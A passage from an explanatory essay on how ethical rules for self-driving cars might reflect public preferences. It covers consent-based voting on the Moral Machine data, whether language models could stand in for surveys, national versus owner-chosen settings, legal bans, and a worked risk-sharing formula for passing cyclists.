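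Suppose each citizen of the invented town accepts two rules and rejects the one they rank last. Rule C has 25 supporters and 75 opponents, so it fails. Rule A has 75 supporters, and its 25 opponents all prefer both of the other rules. The left side is 25/75, or one third, and the right side is 1 − 2/3, also one third. A therefore just passes, and one more opponent would have blocked it. Dong and colleagues then add a further test, under which any options that everyone accepts eliminate the rest. Everyone accepts B, so only B remains.

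The result also depends on which options are listed. If someone added a rule D that was almost the same as C, and C's supporters liked it as much, then A's opponents would prefer three of the four rules to A. The right side would fall to a quarter, and they could block A without changing their minds about it. Drafting the list therefore needs as much oversight as counting the votes.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine's data, treating 137 countries as the voters. They estimated 24 moral weights for each country from the choices of the site's visitors there, and generated 100 random policies for each of 60 trial elections. The blocking rule never let through a policy that most countries rejected. Typically, 61 percent of the countries approved of the least popular policy that survived it, compared with 52 percent under a plain majority rule. With the further test added,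 all 137 countries approved of every surviving policy.

Nobody had approved any of these policies, so the apparent agreement rests on the researchers' assumptions about what each country would approve. In half of the elections, they assumed that a country approves the 20, 30 or 40 policies that best fit its weights. In the other half, they assumed that a country approves any policy that agrees with it on more than half of the dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion. Treating each country as one voter, regardless of its population or internal disagreement, also removed most of the disagreement before the elections began.

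The protection for minorities made little difference on this data. By Dong's measure, a plain majority rule never overrode a minority too harshly in the 60 Moral Machine elections, but it did in 37 of 60 elections about who should receive a donated kidney. Elections in which real citizens voted on real rules would be a much harder test.

### Could AI models stand in for the public?

The models Noothigattu and Dong used were lists of weights. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could answer questions in words, give reasons, and respond to cases no survey has covered. If engineers trained one to match people's moral choices, a ministry could cheaply consult it thousands of times a day.

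There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave dilemmas about self-driving cars to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and to two versions of it that they had trained further. They trained these versions on solutions to economic games, not on human moral choices. One was trained to act in its own interest, and the other to take into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions answered that the car should save more lives.

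The self-interested version of GPT-4o became less willing to buy a car that minimises deaths when relatives were on board. Bonnefon's respondents had been similarly reluctant. The moral version's willingness did not depend on who the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently gave answers that favoured other people over itself, even when the personal stakes were high. A ministry that had polled the original model instead of the public would have missed the social dilemma, and might have concluded that a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers would not deter buyers.

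Newer models may well do better, and one trained on human choices should reproduce the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. Lu and colleagues mention Centaur, a model that other researchers trained on a large body of human behaviour to predict what people will do. But such a model's predictions still depend on the questions people were asked. A model trained on forced choices between a child and a pensioner would predict that nearly everyone wants to save the child, and might never reveal that most people would choose equal treatment if they had that option.

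A language model standing in for the public would also miss the disagreement that a survey is meant to find. Lu and colleagues cite research in which language models differed from typical human behaviour mainly by being more cooperative and altruistic, and other research in which they gave unrealistically precise answers to questions whose answers groups of people can only estimate. A ministry that wants to know what an angry minority will say needs a model that reproduces that anger. People also change their minds when they talk to each other, as happened in the British workshops and the Finnish discussion group. A model could imitate this too, but officials could check its accuracy only by holding a real discussion.

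Even if all this worked perfectly and the model were an excellent forecaster, it couldn't give the public a say. Election officials who knew the result in advance would still have to hold the election, because part of the point is that people get to decide, and can surprise everyone. AI models would be useful for testing a questionnaire before it goes to real people, for instance to spot confusing wording or find the cases likely to divide people most.

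### Different rules in different countries

One response to conflicting preferences is to let each country have its own rule. Awad and colleagues expect resistance to a given rule to vary by country. They suggest, for example, that cars which protect law-abiding pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers might be welcomed in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. The anger is a guess, because visitors from all five countries preferred to spare the law-abiding, and a weaker preference for a rule isn't opposition to it.

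National rules would only partly settle disagreements between countries. A car that crosses the Rhine from Strasbourg to Kehl leaves France, which is in the cluster of countries that most favoured the young, and enters Germany, whose law forbids weighing people by age. The car's software could switch rules at the border, but pedestrians can't adjust so easily, and a French child in Kehl might not expect a rule that gives children no priority.

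Separate national rules based on average preferences would hide disagreements within each country, which may be larger than the differences between countries. Before adopting a national rule, a designer would have to survey a representative sample in each country and include equal treatment as a possible answer. The designer should also check that countries differ on the question the rule addresses. Krügel and Uhl found similar views about risk in eight countries, so separate rules may be least useful for ordinary driving, where cars need rules most often.

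### Letting the owner choose

Another way to avoid a single rule is to let users choose their car's ethical setting. Geisslinger and colleagues consider user choice important because people may want their cars to have different ethical priorities. This option also sounds liberal, because nobody has to buy a car that acts against their convictions.

Savulescu and colleagues object that people would program their cars to save themselves, or more likely their families, and that this would leave everybody worse off. Suppose a selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 1 per million trips but adds a total of 3 to the risk of other people in town. Whatever the neighbours do, each owner is safer with the selfish setting. But if all of them choose it, each owner's risk falls by 1 because of their own setting and rises by about 3 because of everyone else's. Residents without a car face only the increase.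 Savulescu and colleagues think this collective action problem needs laws, as reducing carbon emissions does.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to every setting. An owner could be free to accept more risk than the law requires in order to protect people outside the car, as long as everyone else in it agreed. But few settings affect only the person who chooses them. A "brisk" driving mode that leaves cyclists less room shifts risk onto them, even though it isn't presented as a choice about anyone's life. A robotaxi has no private owner on board, so the company would choose the setting or sell the choice to passengers.

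Letting owners choose their cars' settings resolves disagreements among owners about how much danger each will accept, but it hides the larger disagreement between people inside cars and people outside, who aren't offered the choice. To find out whether a setting was harmless, a designer would have to measure which settings people choose and how each one changes the risk to everyone nearby. Testing one car at a time wouldn't be enough, because the effect of a setting depends on how many other cars use it.

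### Fixed prohibitions, with freedom inside them

A government can also forbid a few things and leave the rest to engineers, as Germany did when it banned weighting lives by personal characteristics. This fits Dong's idea of consent, since people may agree more easily on what a car must never do than on the best thing it could do. In the invented town, everyone except C's supporters ranks C last, so a ban on C would have wide support even if people still disagreed about A and B.

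A ban settles only the matters it covers. The manufacturer then chooses between A and B, probably without a vote or an announcement, and two companies could make opposite choices and both obey the law.

The ban may also fail to prevent the discrimination it was meant to prevent. Geisslinger's planner ignores age, but it estimates harm partly from the masses of whoever collides. For a pedestrian hit by a car, the formula uses the car's share of the combined mass. With a 1,500-kilogram car, this share is 98 percent for a 30-kilogram child and 95 percent for an 80-kilogram adult. If engineers gave the planner people's real weights, it would calculate a slightly greater change of speed for the child, and so would usually protect the child slightly more. A lawyer could argue either that this is discrimination by age or that it is just physics.

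A designer would therefore have to run the same scene many times, changing only the person in the road, and measure whether the car's speed, distance or path changes, rather than just search the code for a variable called "age". It would help to include people whom sensors detect poorly.

### A formula for sharing risk

The most explicit option is to write the trade-off into the software. Suppose a car can make either a close pass or a wide pass around a cyclist. The wide pass gives the cyclist more room but brings the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The table gives invented risks of serious injury per million trips.

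| | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Wide pass | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 |

A town that wants the fewest injuries should choose the close pass, because its total risk is lower. If the town wants to protect whoever is in most danger, it should choose the wide pass, which lowers the highest risk to any one person, although it adds 2 units to the occupant's risk and takes only 1.5 off the cyclist's. Principle 6 of the British draft, which is against disproportionate increases in any group's risk, could count against either pass, depending on which one human drivers use now.

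A formula can combine the two aims. Suppose each position's score is its total risk plus $w$ times its higher individual risk, and the car picks the position with the lower score. The close pass scores $5 + 4w$ and the wide pass scores $5.5 + 3w$, so the car passes wide when $w$ is greater than 0.5. The formula of Geisslinger and colleagues is similar, but its "maximin" term depends on how bad the worst possible harm is, not on how likely it is. If a collision would injure the cyclist equally badly in both positions, and the cyclist would be the worst hurt, that term doesn't affect the choice. Their cap on risk could affect it. A cap of 3.5 would forbid only the close pass, while a cap of 2.8 would forbid both, and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist.

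Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights for the principles they tested, with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk. Across 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, the highest risks to other road users were clearly lower with the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with either planner. There were few crashes, so this could be chance. The simulation left out the principle of responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

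*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises this planner for assessing everyone's risk from the car's point of view. This is a good criticism, because a car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may detect that it has plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know it is there and could move over. The paper also faults the planner for ignoring differences in how badly each side would be hurt, which seems unfair because Geisslinger's harm estimate treats cyclists and car occupants differently.

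The paper's own planner averages the risk from the car's perspective with the risk from everyone else's. In 683 simulated scenes, a car that did this took on about 7 to 9 percent more risk than one that considered only its own risk, and the risk to each of the others fell by 8 to 22 percent. A car that considered only the others did worst overall, because it put itself in so much danger. The averaging car also drove more boldly when other drivers had a good idea of its movements. In one scene, it merged into a narrow gap when they did and waited for a larger gap when they didn't. But the researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, because models of what people expect a car to do are still at an early stage.

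A formula determines which trade-off the car makes, and the car makes the same one every time. The numbers that go into the formula can contain judgements that are easy to miss, such as how much worse a broken leg is than a bruise. A designer would need to know how likely each collision is, how badly it would hurt each person, and how well each person can see the car coming. These risks are hard to check on the road. Even after ten million trips with each lane position, with an expected 40 cyclists injured with the close pass and 25 with the wide one, the difference could still just about be due to chance.

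Someone must also choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave this to "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users", which brings back the problem of the invented town. The problem is easier here because a single weight lies on a scale from low to high, so the town can take the middle one of everyone's preferred values. Suppose 40 citizens want $w$ to be 0, 35 want 0.4 and 25 want 0.7. The middle value is 0.4, and the car passes close. The average, 0.315, gives the same result. But if the 25 who want 0.7 claim to want 2, the average rises to 0.64 and the car passes wide, while the middle value stays at 0.4. Feffer and colleagues discuss such methods because they are harder to manipulate. They protect less against manipulation when there are several weights that affect each other.

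Existing surveys give some idea of what people might choose. In the German survey on lane position described in Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, respondents moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. They seem to have cared more about the total than about the person in most danger, at least when the numbers were unequal. The survey can't show what they would choose for one cyclist and one occupant. Hardly anyone could say whether they want $w$ to be 0.4 or 0.7, so it would be better to show people the two ways of passing, with the risks of each, and ask which they would choose if they didn't know whether they would be on the bicycle or in the car.
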